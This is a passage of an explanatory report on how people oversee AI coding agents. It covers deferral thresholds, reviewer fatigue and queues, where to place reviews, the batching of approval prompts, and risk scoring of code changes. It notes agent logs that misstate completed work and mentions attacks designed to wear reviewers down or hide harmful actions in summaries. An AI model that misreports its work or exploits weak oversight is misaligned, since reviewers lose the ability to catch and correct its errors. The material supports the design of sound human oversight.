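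One reason may be that the system couldn't predict which analysts would be right. In both scenarios where false alarms were penalized least, its ranking of how likely analysts were to be correct was worse than chance. The test also doesn't show how many cases people should review, because Alves and colleagues fixed the workloads in advance. The classifier and the analysts each received roughly a tenth of the flagged cases, so the gains came from matching cases to people.

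Most software teams don't have the records that DeCCaF needs. Its second model learned from about 2,900 decisions per analyst, each with a known correct answer. A team may have thousands of past approvals but not know which ones were mistakes. The team could still use the idea informally by sending migrations to the people who know the database and limiting how many each person gets per day.

Giving the best reviewer the hardest cases can also make that person look worse than reviewers who get easier ones. Alves and colleagues suggest giving everyone some randomly chosen cases so that managers can compare reviewers fairly and the system can keep learning.

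Later work relaxes some of DeCCaF's assumptions. While assigning tasks, Wu and colleagues learn how good each person or model is, instead of relying only on past records. Other researchers study cases that arrive continuously and reviewers who get worse as they work.

### Queues and moving thresholds

Permission prompts and pull requests arrive throughout the day, often while the reviewer is busy, so a reviewer who has enough time on average can still build up a backlog. The simplest standard model of this is the M/M/1 queue. It assumes one reviewer who takes items in the order they arrive, arrivals that occur independently at a constant average rate, and review times that follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few long ones. Nobody withdraws an item, and the queue can grow without limit. If reviews can keep up with arrivals, the average time from arrival to decision,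 in hours, is:

1 / (reviews per hour − arrivals per hour)

If a reviewer can handle ten items an hour and eight arrive, an item takes half an hour on average from arrival to completion, including six minutes for the review itself. If arrivals rise by 19%, to 9.5 an hour, the average time quadruples to two hours. At ten arrivals an hour, the backlog has no stable average and tends to keep growing.

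Waits in real queues will differ, and they will be longer when agents finish work in bursts, as they often do, or when reviewers take breaks. Making review times more predictable reduces the wait. At eight arrivals an hour, the average wait before a review would fall from 24 minutes to 12 if every review took exactly six minutes.

Most of the delay from an extra item falls on other items. In this model, when eight items arrive an hour, a small increase in arrivals adds about 2.5 hours of delay per extra item. Half an hour of that is the item's own, and the other two hours fall on the rest of the queue. At 9.5 arrivals an hour, each extra item adds 40 hours, of which 38 fall on other items. If an hour's delay costs the team $5, an extra item costs $12.50 in delay at the lower arrival rate and $200 at the higher one. A review that prevents $30 in losses is therefore worth adding only at the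 lower rate.

The threshold for sending an item to a person should therefore rise as the backlog grows. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) studies this problem on social platforms. Facebook reported about 60 billion posts a month and 15,000 reviewers in 2023, or four million posts per reviewer each month. According to the paper, platforms typically use fixed thresholds, sending a post to a person when its estimated harmfulness falls within a middle range. Reviewers fall behind when many such posts arrive at once, and when few arrive, they have spare time while errors outside the range go unexamined.

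Their algorithm sends a post to a person only if the weighted loss that review could avoid exceeds the delay the post would add. It estimates that delay from the number of similar posts already waiting. The loss depends on both the average harm of that type of post and how much the harm varies. By the same reasoning, a type of code change that is usually harmless but occasionally disastrous may deserve review before one that is always slightly questionable.

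Saketos and colleagues prove that the best confidence threshold for letting a model answer a question, rather than sending it to experts, depends on the backlog. In their main experiment, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for sending a question to an expert, and 0.03 per round for each question in the queue. Experts finish a review in 35% of rounds. Without the waiting penalty, the system should send a question to an expert whenever the model's chance of being right is below 75%. With it, their formula sets the threshold at no more than about 69% and lowers it as the queue grows.

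Taking the queue into account made no difference when the experts could finish each review before the next question arrived, but it became important when they were slower. The experts in this model never make mistakes, so a longer queue causes delay but no extra errors.

A moving threshold is unsuitable for decisions the team has reserved for people. A medical software release shouldn't skip review just because the queue is long. For other decisions, the team needs to choose in advance whether an item below the threshold runs, is blocked or waits until reviewers are less busy. An ordinary refactor can often wait until the next day, but an agent stopped partway through a migration may leave the database unusable while it waits.

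### How more review can make a system less safe

If tired or overloaded reviewers catch fewer errors, extra reviews can do harm as well as cause delay. The argument has three premises:

1. A reviewer's detection rate falls as their load rises.
2. Each escalation adds to that load, without giving the reviewer more time or help.
3. The extra items are less risky than those already chosen, because the software escalates the riskiest ones first.

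The conclusion is that, beyond some point, escalating more items lets more harm through.

The lower detection rate later in Anthropic's sessions is consistent with the first premise but doesn't prove it. Detection could fall because reviewers tire or because the added items make harmful ones rarer in the queue.

Let *V* be the total expected loss from the items already in the queue if nobody stops them, and let *v* be the same figure for an added item. If the detection rate falls from *q*₁ to *q*₂, the loss prevented changes by:

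*q*₂·*v* − (*q*₁ − *q*₂)·*V*

Adding an item for review has two effects. The reviewer may catch a problem in the new item, and this effect can't be negative, because even a careless review catches at least as much as no review. The new item also takes attention from the others, and all the harm comes from this second effect. This analysis leaves out the time that reviews take and the harm from mistaken rejections, both of which make extra reviews less attractive.

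Suppose a reviewer receives 50 items, each with an expected loss of $100, and stops 80% of the errors. The reviews prevent $4,000 in expected losses. The team then adds 50 items with an expected loss of $10 each, and the reviewer now stops only 60% of the errors. The new reviews prevent $300, but the original 50 now prevent only $3,000, so doubling the number of items reviewed reduces the total loss prevented by $700, to $3,300.

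The extra reviews would still have helped if the detection rate had stayed above about 73%. If the added items had also carried $100 of risk each, the reviewer would have prevented $6,000 in losses even at a 60% detection rate. With equally risky items, more review could do harm only if the detection rate fell by more than half.

The conclusion also fails if someone else reviews the added items, because those items then take no attention from the first 50. If a reviewer tires during the day but reads the riskiest items first, less risky items added at the end don't reduce the attention the earlier ones received. Reviewers can choose this order for pull requests, which can usually wait, but not for permission prompts that have to be answered as they arrive.

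The argument also assumes that actions run if nobody reviews them. If the software blocks unreviewed actions instead, every escalation creates a chance that a person will approve something harmful, so escalating more can reduce safety even if reviewers never tire. Blocking everything is safe but prevents the agent from doing much of its work.

### Turan's simulation

Turan tested the argument in a simulation published in June 2026. When the simulated reviewer stopped every dangerous action, escalating almost everything gave the lowest penalty. Turan then replaced that reviewer with one who tires, using the same 125 labelled actions and the same risk scores from a language model. The probability that the reviewer stops a dangerous action after ℓ reviews is:

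r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 · max(0, ℓ − C))

*C* is the reviewer's capacity, measured in reviews. Up to that number, the reviewer never misses. Each review after that lowers reliability by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25, reliability is 80% at the 35th review and 20% from the 65th onward.

Turan varied the risk score at which the software escalates an action and calculated the share of dangerous actions that got through, either because the software allowed them or because the reviewer missed them.

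| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at the best share | Dangerous actions let through when escalating everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At all three capacities, escalating everything lets through more danger than escalating about two thirds of the actions. With a capacity of 25, choosing the best share to escalate reduces the danger let through by 15 percentage points, but adding capacity also helps. Doubling the capacity to 50 and choosing the best share again reduces the danger by another 20 percentage points.

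Turan assumed the fatigue curve instead of fitting it to data from people, and says the result follows directly from this assumption. A different curve would change the best share of actions to escalate. For example, if the reviewer could handle all 125 actions without tiring, escalating everything would let nothing through.

The best share of actions to escalate also depends on the actions Turan chose. Of the 125, 83 count as dangerous, a far higher proportion than in ordinary work. These include 52 that need a person's approval but might be acceptable, such as installing a software package. When nearly every action is harmless, the best share could be much smaller.

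The labels are also disputable. They are one person's judgments, and the majority view of Turan's three simulated reviewers matched them only 74% of the time. Agreement among all three reviewers was 0.52. The cautious and compliance-minded reviewers reached 0.71 with each other, but the pragmatic one reached only 0.42 and 0.47 with them. The pragmatic reviewer considered only 38 actions unsafe, while escalating 64% of the set sends 80 to a person. A team with the pragmatic reviewer's attitude to risk would probably escalate fewer actions, and would also disagree with Turan about how much danger got through.

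### Deferring less as the reviewer tires

Turan uses one threshold for the whole set of actions. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026), Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues instead let the decision to involve a person depend on how many cases that person has already handled. Their system, FALCON, might send a difficult case to a fresh expert but leave a similar one to the model later in the session.

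The simulated expert warms up and then tires. In one example, accuracy starts at 90%, rises to 100% after 5% of the session's workload, and then falls along an S-shaped curve towards 70%. It is at 85% after 37.5% of the workload. Only cases the expert handles cause fatigue, and each adds the same amount. The expert doesn't recover until the next session.

FALCON learns by trial and error over many simulated sessions. For each case, it uses the image and the expert's workload so far to choose between the expert and the model, and receives a reward if the answer is correct. Because handing over a case makes the expert less accurate later, FALCON must learn when to save the expert for a harder case. Upper and lower limits on the expert's share of the work keep the system from overusing the expert or leaving them out. If the share goes outside these limits, training adds a penalty that grows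 until the share is back within them.

Zhang and colleagues compared FALCON with four methods that assume experts' accuracy stays constant. The tests used four image sets, including images of everyday objects and colon tissue. The score averages accuracy over every possible division of work between the model and the expert. FALCON beat the best of these methods by 0.9 to 3.0 points out of 100.

Its lead was larger when experts tired noticeably. The following results are for the everyday objects, using versions of each method that had not trained specifically on the fatigue pattern in the test:

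| Expert's performance | FALCON | Best competing method |
|---|---|---|
| Stays above 80% | 79.7 | 77.3 |
| Declines gradually | 76.2 | 71.6 |
| Falls from above 90% to below 50% | 71.7 | 67.5 |

When experts tired, dividing the work between the expert and the model was better than giving all of it to either, but it had no benefit over leaving all the work to experts who stayed accurate. The model was right only 65% of the time on these images, so it was worse than a fresh expert but better than an exhausted one.

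No people took part in the experiments. The section on "real-world human studies" applies a published fatigue curve to the colon-tissue images. The curve comes from radiologists reading mammograms, whose recall fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. FALCON also did best with this curve. Using it makes the simulated pattern of fatigue more realistic, but doesn't test whether a real reviewer would make better decisions with FALCON.

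The assumption that every case is equally tiring fits code review poorly, since a refactor that takes 40 minutes to review is probably more tiring than an update that takes three. A team could count minutes of review instead of cases, and gradually raise the threshold for optional interruptions during a session. It would need data on its own reviewers to decide how quickly to raise the threshold.

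### How review burden depends on reviewer quality

A team may start from a required success rate and ask how much review it takes to get there. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, do this for agents that audit medical records. An agent might have to decide whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It gives a verdict and a confidence level, and the system accepts the verdict if the confidence is high enough or sends it to a clinician if not. The combined success rate is:

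success rate = (share accepted × success among accepted cases) + (share reviewed × success among reviewed cases)

Across 750 cases, GPT-5.4 alone was right 72.8% of the time and Sonnet 5 alone was right 72.5%. To qualify for a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2% of cases, and Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%. If the cases had been chosen at random, people would have had to review nearly half of them for either system, according to the formula with the study's five-point safety margin added. Sonnet 5's confidence was therefore much more useful than GPT-5.4's for choosing which cases to review.

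Clinicians did not review these cases. Chatrath and colleagues instead assume that 90% of reviewed cases end up with the right answer, and they say that their results depend on this. Under this assumption, the combined success rate cannot exceed 90%, because the cases accepted without review had a success rate below 90% at every threshold they observed. To make the assumption easier to check, they propose reporting the lowest success rate among reviewed cases at which the system would still meet its target.

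The success rate among reviewed cases isn't the same as the detection rate, because many of the agent's answers are already right. Suppose an agent is right 70% of the time, the target is 80%, and the team reviews cases at random. Reviewers correct every error they detect and never spoil a right answer. The amount of review needed then depends heavily on how many errors they detect:

| Detection rate | Success among reviewed cases | Share of cases to review |
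|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 33% |
| 67% | 90% | 50% |
| 50% | 85% | 67% |
| 39% | 82% | 85% |
| 33% | 80% | 100% |
| 13.6% | 74% | Target out of reach |

Assuming 90% success among reviewed cases therefore requires people to catch two thirds of the errors, which is more demanding than it may sound. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* fixed 39% of silent defects. At that rate, this team would have to review 85% of its cases. At the 13.6% rate from Anthropic's planted-command experiment, it would miss the target even if it reviewed every case. These rates come from different tasks, so they show only how much the required amount of review depends on the catch rate. A useful confidence score would reduce that amount, but not below the 33% in the first row unless it could pick out errors better than chance.

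Chatrath and colleagues note that success among reviewed cases may change with the threshold, since the selected cases may be harder than average. It may also change because people have more to review. Suppose the agent alone succeeds in 70% of cases, and success among reviewed cases falls steadily from 95% when the team reviews hardly any to 70% when it reviews them all. If the team ignored this decline, it would calculate that reviewing 40% of cases achieves the 80% target. But success among reviewed cases would have fallen to 85%, making the combined rate 76%. The combined rate peaks at about 76.3%, when the team reviews half the cases, and falls back to 70% when it reviews them all. To reach 80%, the team would need more reviewers, a better agent or a better way to pick the cases most likely to be wrong.

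## Where in the work to place the review

A reviewer can spend 20 minutes on an agent's plan, one of its commands or the finished code, and can catch different errors in each. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of research on agents, points out that a person approving a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong argument in a command, while a person who sees every command may miss the one that matters among hundreds.

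| Review of | What the reviewer sees | What can still change | Work lost on rejection | Errors invisible there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The plan | The intended steps | Everything | Minutes of planning | Wrong targets, and bugs in code that doesn't exist yet |
| A single action | One command, and sometimes its target | That command | Usually one step | Mistakes in the plan, missing steps, harm from a sequence |
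| A milestone | A completed part, such as a trial run | Later steps, and earlier ones that are reversible | The work since the last milestone | Faults in later steps |
| The finished result | The whole change and its test results | Whether to release it | Up to the whole task | Problems in other programs, or under live conditions |
| The released system | Effects on real data | Whatever the team can undo or repair | The task, the release and the repairs | Damage that nobody has measured or reported yet |

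### One migration through all five reviews

In the address task, suppose the live database holds 40,000 customers and the test database holds 500. The agent plans to create the new table, copy the addresses, switch the application to the new table and delete the old column, first on the test database and then on the live one. Two things are wrong. A settings file that should point to the test database points to the live one, so the test run will change real data. And the invoicing program, which another team maintains, still reads the old column at the end of every month.

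A developer reviewing the plan can't see the wrong target, because the plan should include rehearsing on the test database and the agent may not have opened the settings file yet. The developer could spot the invoicing problem only if they knew how that program works. Sending the plan back would lose about five minutes of the agent's work.

The agent first asks permission to run "python3 migrate.py --env test", which looks right. If the prompt also showed the database's real address and its 40,000 records, the developer could catch the mistake before it did any damage. Suppose the developer does, and the agent corrects the file. Hours later, the agent asks to delete the old column from the live database. The database and column are correct, and the copied addresses match. The developer has no reason to refuse, because this time the mistake is in the plan.

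According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, Claude Code and Cursor request approval for each command by default, while other products request approval for each tool the agent calls. Approval for a database query tool could cover both the test and live databases.

If nobody notices the wrong target at the prompt, a milestone review after the copying could still catch it, because the agent would report 40,000 copied addresses when the reviewer expects 500. The team would lose perhaps an hour of work and have to remove an unwanted table from the live database. But the milestone has to come before the deletion, because by the end of a full rehearsal the agent would have deleted the live column.

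The agent submits the finished change after three hours of work. The code is tidy and the tests pass. The invoicing program is in another repository, so a reviewer who reads only the changed lines won't see it. The reviewer would probably find it by searching all the company's code for the column's name, but much of the agent's work may then need redoing.

After release, the fault appears when invoices go out without addresses. If the team has deleted the old column, they have to restore it from a backup. If they kept it, the invoicing program can use it again once somebody has copied back the addresses that customers changed in the meantime. The team should therefore keep the old column until at least one invoice run has succeeded, because a review of the released system would find no sign of the fault until invoices go out.

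### How many milestones

*Agent-Native Applications* separates checkpoints that designers write into the specification from reviews that arise during the work. A team can plan a checkpoint to come before a deletion, but it can't plan one for a discrepancy that nobody expects.

More frequent milestones limit how much work a mistake can spoil, but each one takes a reviewer's time. Suppose an agent works for *T* hours and has a probability *p* of going wrong, with the mistake equally likely to happen at any moment. The team holds *n* evenly spaced reviews, the last of them at the end, and the next review always catches the mistake. On average, the agent then wastes half the interval between two reviews. If an hour of wasted work costs *w* and a review costs *c*:

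expected cost = p·T·w / (2n) + n·c

The expected cost is lowest when the number of reviews is n = √(p·T·w / (2c)), where p is the chance that the task goes wrong, T is its length in hours, w is the cost of each wasted hour and c is the cost of each review. For an eight-hour task with a 50% chance of going wrong, $40 for each wasted hour and $5 for each review, the best number is four, at an expected cost of $40. With a single review at the end, the expected cost would be $85, the same as with a review every half hour.

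The figures are invented, and real reviewers miss mistakes. The formula also counts only wasted work, so it can't justify skipping a review before a step that destroys data. A team might place its first milestone before the most dangerous step and use the formula to decide whether any others are worthwhile.

### When the plan looks right

People reject plans far more often than permission prompts, but that doesn't mean they recognise the bad plans. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people worked with an agent on six simulated everyday tasks, such as booking a trip or paying by credit card. Some could edit the plan, some could correct each step as the agent carried it out, some could do both, and the rest could do neither.

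One task closely resembles the wrong-database case. The plan was correct, but at the second step the agent often chose a travel itinerary that didn't match the request. When people could not intervene, 6% of the results were right. This rose to 23% when people could correct the agent's actions, but fell to 3% when they could edit only the plan. The actions were therefore the right place for review, but most people still missed the error.

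Three other tasks began with flawed plans, and many participants trusted the plans anyway. He and colleagues scored how well trust matched plan quality, and the scores ranged from 0.03 to 0.27 on these tasks, compared with 0.75 to 0.97 on the tasks with good plans. Editing raised success slightly, from zero to 10%, where one step of the plan combined two actions and so led the agent to skip a transaction.

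Editing could also make a good plan worse. On one task with a flawless plan, success fell from 95% to 75% when people could edit the plan but not correct the steps. This is another example of the harm from mistaken rejections, and a reason not to require changes as proof that somebody has reviewed a plan. The participants were online workers, and a developer who knows the database would presumably judge a migration plan better.

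When a developer approves a plan in Claude Code, the option they choose also sets the permission mode for the work that follows, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a third-party guide. A developer who likes the plan may therefore give up, without much thought, the chance to check each edit. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed design, treats approving a plan and authorising its execution as separate decisions. Changes to an authorised plan may need a new check, and the software records what the agent did separately from what it proposed. By comparing the two records, a reviewer would at least see that the agent rehearsed on a database that wasn't in the plan.

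### How 17 developers oversee their agents

Microsoft researchers interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 and published the results in June 2026 as *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. They found that developers exercised control in advance, planned jointly with the agent, monitored it live and reviewed its work afterwards.

Some developers worked hard to control the agent in advance, for example by maintaining a file of standing instructions or a list of things it may never delete. Others kept the default settings. Several felt they had little control over how the agent worked, which the researchers attribute partly to developers relying on a prompt for each task instead of standing instructions.

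During joint planning, developers questioned the agent's design choices, divided the work into pieces small enough to test separately, and sometimes wrote the crucial lines themselves. They hoped to save time on later review, but found it hard to know how much to spell out. They often couldn't predict which details the agent would fill in sensibly, and explaining everything could cancel the benefit of using an agent.

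Few developers monitored their agents live, and those who did mostly glanced at the logs. The researchers suspect the tasks were too short to need it. Developers noticed trouble from rough signs, such as an unusually long run. Correcting the agent partway through often failed. One developer usually had to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again, so a late interruption can waste good work as well as bad.

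These habits differ from the shift towards monitoring among experienced Claude Code users, perhaps because the developers Microsoft interviewed gave their agents small tasks. Other research raises doubts about how much monitoring achieves. Some practitioners interviewed by Salerno and colleagues skipped the agent's displayed reasoning because it took too long to read. *ParallelPilot* (2026) tested a control panel for developers who run several coding agents at once. The panel helped developers keep track of the agents, but they did not necessarily feel more confident about checking the work or intervening.

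The developers in Microsoft's study talked most about reviewing an agent's work after it was finished. How thoroughly they did this depended on the project. Some let agents run freely on prototypes, while one developer said of serious software, "I read every single line. I approve every single line." Unfamiliar code was slow to review, and after each correction developers felt they had to read everything again, because the agent might have changed other parts too. So when a team rejects a finished change, it loses the agent's work and also has to do a second review.

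To save time, the developers used four shortcuts:

- They treated the plan as a faithful account of what the agent had done. In the migration, this would miss the wrong database.
- They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One developer argued that nobody would need to read the code if the tests captured everything the product's designers wanted. In the migration, the tests would also have to cover a program that the agent never touched.
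- They skimmed summaries, function names and explanations for anything odd. This can reveal a missing file, but an accurate-looking summary can also conceal a mistake.
- They trusted the agent on unfamiliar subjects. One developer released a feature written in Go, a programming language the developer had not known a month earlier.

The researchers see these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to systems that produce more than people can read. That seems fair, but interviews can't measure how many errors the shortcuts let through. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, where computing costs hardly affected their choices. The first two shortcuts are especially risky together, because an agent that misunderstands a task can write a plausible plan and tests based on the same misunderstanding.

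### What people notice in finished work

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people find errors in an agent's completed work. The agent was Magentic-UI, which browses the web and shows its plan, a description of each action, summaries and screenshots. Each of the three studies involved 12 employees of a large technology firm.

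In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent estimated a youth price that it couldn't find, and only three participants noticed the estimate. In another task, a participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items added to a shopping cart, but the cart contained only two.

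*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) recommends giving users evidence from the system itself, such as screenshots or short replays. A screenshot of the cart would have shown the missing item. In the migration, a direct count of the records in each database would serve the same purpose.

The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished task. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised that it was wrong 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written summary linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions. People who accepted wrong answers often said the process had looked reasonable. The list took longest to review, though. The comparison is also rough because each format came with different tasks.

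For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a display that linked the list of requirements and assumptions to the agent's detailed record. Twelve new participants judged four answers with the new display and four with a version of the ordinary one. Half the answers were wrong.

| | Ordinary display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when participants recognised a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
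| Average confidence when they accepted a wrong answer, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The difference in accuracy is two judgments out of 48. The published figures imply that participants recognised 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so the two additional correct judgments came from right answers that people no longer rejected. In the terms used for the value of a review, the new display lowered *c* and perhaps *r*, but left the detection rate *q* at 54%.

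The increase in confidence is worrying because a confident reviewer is less likely to ask for a second opinion. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks beside requirements contributed to the increase. They had prepared the display by hand and ticked every requirement that the agent's record listed as met, even if it had not been. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were so few participants. Participants could also search the web and redo the tasks themselves, which may have reduced any difference in accuracy.

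Listing assumptions still seems useful for a migration. The assumptions "the settings file names the test database" and "no other program reads this column" would direct the reviewer to both faults. But either one should be marked as confirmed based on a check of the database or a search of the code, not the agent's account.

### Whether the agent waits

With blocking review, the agent does nothing until a person answers. *Sema Code* (2026) describes an engine for coding agents that lets the user approve an operation once, allow it for the whole project, reject it or send a correction for the agent to consider. Sending a correction can save work when a command is nearly right. Four participants in the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wanted a similar alternative to accepting or rejecting.

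Non-blocking review holds back only the action in question. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a design in which the software saves the proposed action with all its details and sends a request to the approver. The agent learns that approval is pending and can work on something else until the answer arrives. While the developer considers deleting the address column, for example, the agent could write documentation. It shouldn't start on code that assumes the column is gone, because a rejection would waste that work.

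Switching tasks hurts agents' performance too. *Switch-SWE* (2026) compared seven coding agents on tasks they either finished without interruption or resumed after working on other unfinished tasks in the same repository. Switching lowered the share they completed by 6 to 15 percentage points and raised the cost for all seven. Some agents confused the requirements of different tasks or lost track of their progress. Blocking until the reviewer answers may therefore be better when an answer is likely within a minute or two, and independent side tasks are safer than related ones.

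During a long wait, the situation may change and make the approval out of date. Chen and colleagues warn of time-of-check/time-of-use failures, in which software checks one state and then acts on another. In *Faramesh* (2026), a proposed control system for agents, a person's approval triggers a new check against the current rules and state instead of running the action directly. This check needs to include the facts the person relied on. If the developer approved the deletion because all 40,000 addresses matched at ten o'clock, the software should compare them again before deleting the column at four.

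### When nobody answers

A request also needs a time limit, or at least a rule for what happens if the approver doesn't respond. *Right to History* (2026) treats an expired request as a rejection. The agent can also stay paused, as section 1 described. Neither default runs the action without approval, but rejection lets the agent try something else, while a pause keeps the original request available.

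If an agent asks a question after switching half the application to a new database table and no one answers, neither continuing nor stopping there is safe. The default should be to return to the last working state, and the team has to prepare that rollback before the migration begins. It is simpler for the agent to ask before the first of several steps that must all finish together, because an unanswered request then leaves everything as it was.

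The time limit should suit the approver's working hours. If requests sent at night expire after five minutes, almost all of them will be rejected, which is safe but wastes the agent's work. For urgent requests, the software could contact a second person before the limit expires. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) finds that major agent platforms have converged on letting an agent resume only after an explicit, recorded decision.

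### The cost of interrupting people

A question takes up more of a person's time than answering it does, because the person also has to return to their own work. Studies of AI assistants that offer help unprompted show that how much an interruption disrupts work depends on its timing. *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025) recorded 398 such offers to programmers, who used 53.3% and ignored or didn't notice 34.7%. The remaining 12.1% disrupted their work. Programmers responded best to offers made after they had changed several lines of code, using 73.1% of them.

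*Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026) found a similar pattern over five days and 229 interventions. Developers were most receptive when they were committing finished work to version control. They were least receptive just after declining an AI edit, when they dismissed 62% of interventions and engaged with 31%. People in both studies were free to ignore the suggestions, so the results support asking at natural breaks but don't show how many minutes people lose to a permission prompt.

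The developer may have no other work under way. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) describes waits that leave users idle for a short, unpredictable time. An extra question may be little burden during such a wait, but the developer is unlikely to inspect anything carefully.

Batching reduces interruptions by presenting several requests together. Suppose 12 requests arrive in a day, one every 40 minutes. Each takes 30 seconds to answer, and the developer needs another five minutes to get back to work after each interruption. Answering the requests in three batches of four takes 21 minutes instead of 66, which saves $90 if the developer's time costs $120 an hour. But the requests wait for a total of 12 hours, so batching is worthwhile only if an hour's wait costs less than $7.50. Non-blocking review lowers that cost because the agents can do other work while they wait.

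Questions about what the user wants are good ones to batch. Two participants in the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wanted the agent's questions grouped into a single interruption. Before the migration starts, the agent could ask all at once about closed accounts, the length of the address field and how long to keep the old column.

### When a batch hides the exception

Batching becomes dangerous when requests look alike but have different consequences. Suppose an agent asks to run the address script on 12 databases, of which 11 are test copies and one is live. The prompt "Run the script on 12 databases?" doesn't show that one is live. A developer who opens three of the 12 at random has a 25% chance of seeing the live one. Twelve separate prompts might be no better, because the developer may have stopped reading by the fourth.

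The software should therefore group requests by how much harm a mistake could do. The live database gets its own prompt, because a mistake there is harder to reverse and reaches customers. The prompt for the remaining group should list every target and highlight differences, such as a much larger number of records. The developer should also be able to reject one item without rejecting the rest.

Attackers could exploit batching too. The *Singapore Consensus* cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down or present harmful actions in harmless-looking summaries. The software should therefore take the targets and effects from the requests themselves, not from the agent's summary.

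Even careful grouping can miss differences that aren't in the software's data. For example, one of the 11 test databases might be in use for a customer demonstration that afternoon, and the request wouldn't show it. A developer who recognises the database's name could still catch this if the prompt lists the names and the batch is short enough to read.

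## Choosing which code changes people read

Whoever opens a pull request describes the proposed change and how they tested it. The review tool shows the added and deleted lines, and reviewers comment, ask for revisions, approve or reject. Coding agents can open pull requests faster than a team can read them, so teams need a way to decide which ones people read and which ones merge after automated checks alone.

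### What people get from reading code

Code review has three main purposes: finding defects, judging design and spreading knowledge of the code. In the address task, a reviewer might notice that the script drops apartment numbers, object that the new table can't hold two addresses per customer, and learn where addresses are now stored. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) adds that programmers keep higher standards when they know peers will examine their work.

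A rule that selects changes only by defect risk loses the other two benefits. Suppose an agent writes a new function for formatting addresses because it didn't find the existing one. The function works and has tests, so its defect score would rightly be low. But developers now have to update both functions whenever the address format changes, and nobody knows there are two.

### Twice as many pull requests

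*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. After adjusting for changes that affected everyone in the same month, the researchers' main estimate is that AI use was associated with a 1.46-fold increase. They are less sure of the size of this increase than its direction, because developers chose when to adopt the AI tools.

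The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines, so the count understates the extra reading. Automated review took over much of the work:

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
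| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

At the start, about 11 of every 100 pull requests had no human review. With 3.1 times as many pull requests and 32% of them unreviewed, that number becomes about 99, a ninefold increase.

Despite this, the share of pull requests that merged stayed roughly flat, moving from 91% to 85%, and the share that reverted earlier changes fell slightly. He and colleagues reasonably interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but the revert rate can't show that quality held up, because people revert a change only if they notice a fault, trace it to that change and decide to undo the change instead of repairing it.

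The researchers estimate that bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests, but they can't tell whether the fixes addressed old faults or new ones. Reverts per developer grew 1.4-fold, so they became a smaller share of the total. Neither measure captures working code that will be hard to modify later.

Automated review doesn't seem to have solved the problem of volume either. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) compared developers' use of AI for review with their difficulty keeping up, and found no support for the claim that AI review eliminates that difficulty. Its interviews suggest that overloaded teams are more likely to adopt these tools, which could hide some of the benefit.

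### Scoring a change before anyone reads it

A risk score estimates how likely a change is to cause a problem, using information that is available before review. Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024), in *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, describe the version Meta used to decide which changes to hold back during busy periods. Its designers chose about a dozen signals from nearly 100 candidates. Together with later additions, the signals fall into six groups:

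- **Size:** how many lines the author added or deleted, relative to the size of the file.
- **Files touched:** how many files the change affects, how complex they are and how many people have worked on them.
- **Ownership:** whether the author created the file, and how many changes they have made before.
- **History:** whether the same file or folder has caused a serious incident, and whether a critical service depends on it.
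- **Test evidence:** how the author tested the change. Meta's review tool warned one author whose test plan was two characters long.
- **Model judgment:** a language model's estimate of the risk after reading the change.

The simplest way to combine such signals is logistic regression. The software multiplies each signal *x* by a weight *b*, adds the results and converts the total into a probability:

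risk = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

It learns the weights from past changes, which engineers have labelled as having caused an incident or not. This method can't determine what a change does, so a change that only adds comments, which can't cause an incident, may score as risky because the file caused one last year. Meta therefore also trained language models on past changes to predict "1" for harmful and "0" for harmless, and used the probability of "1" as the score.

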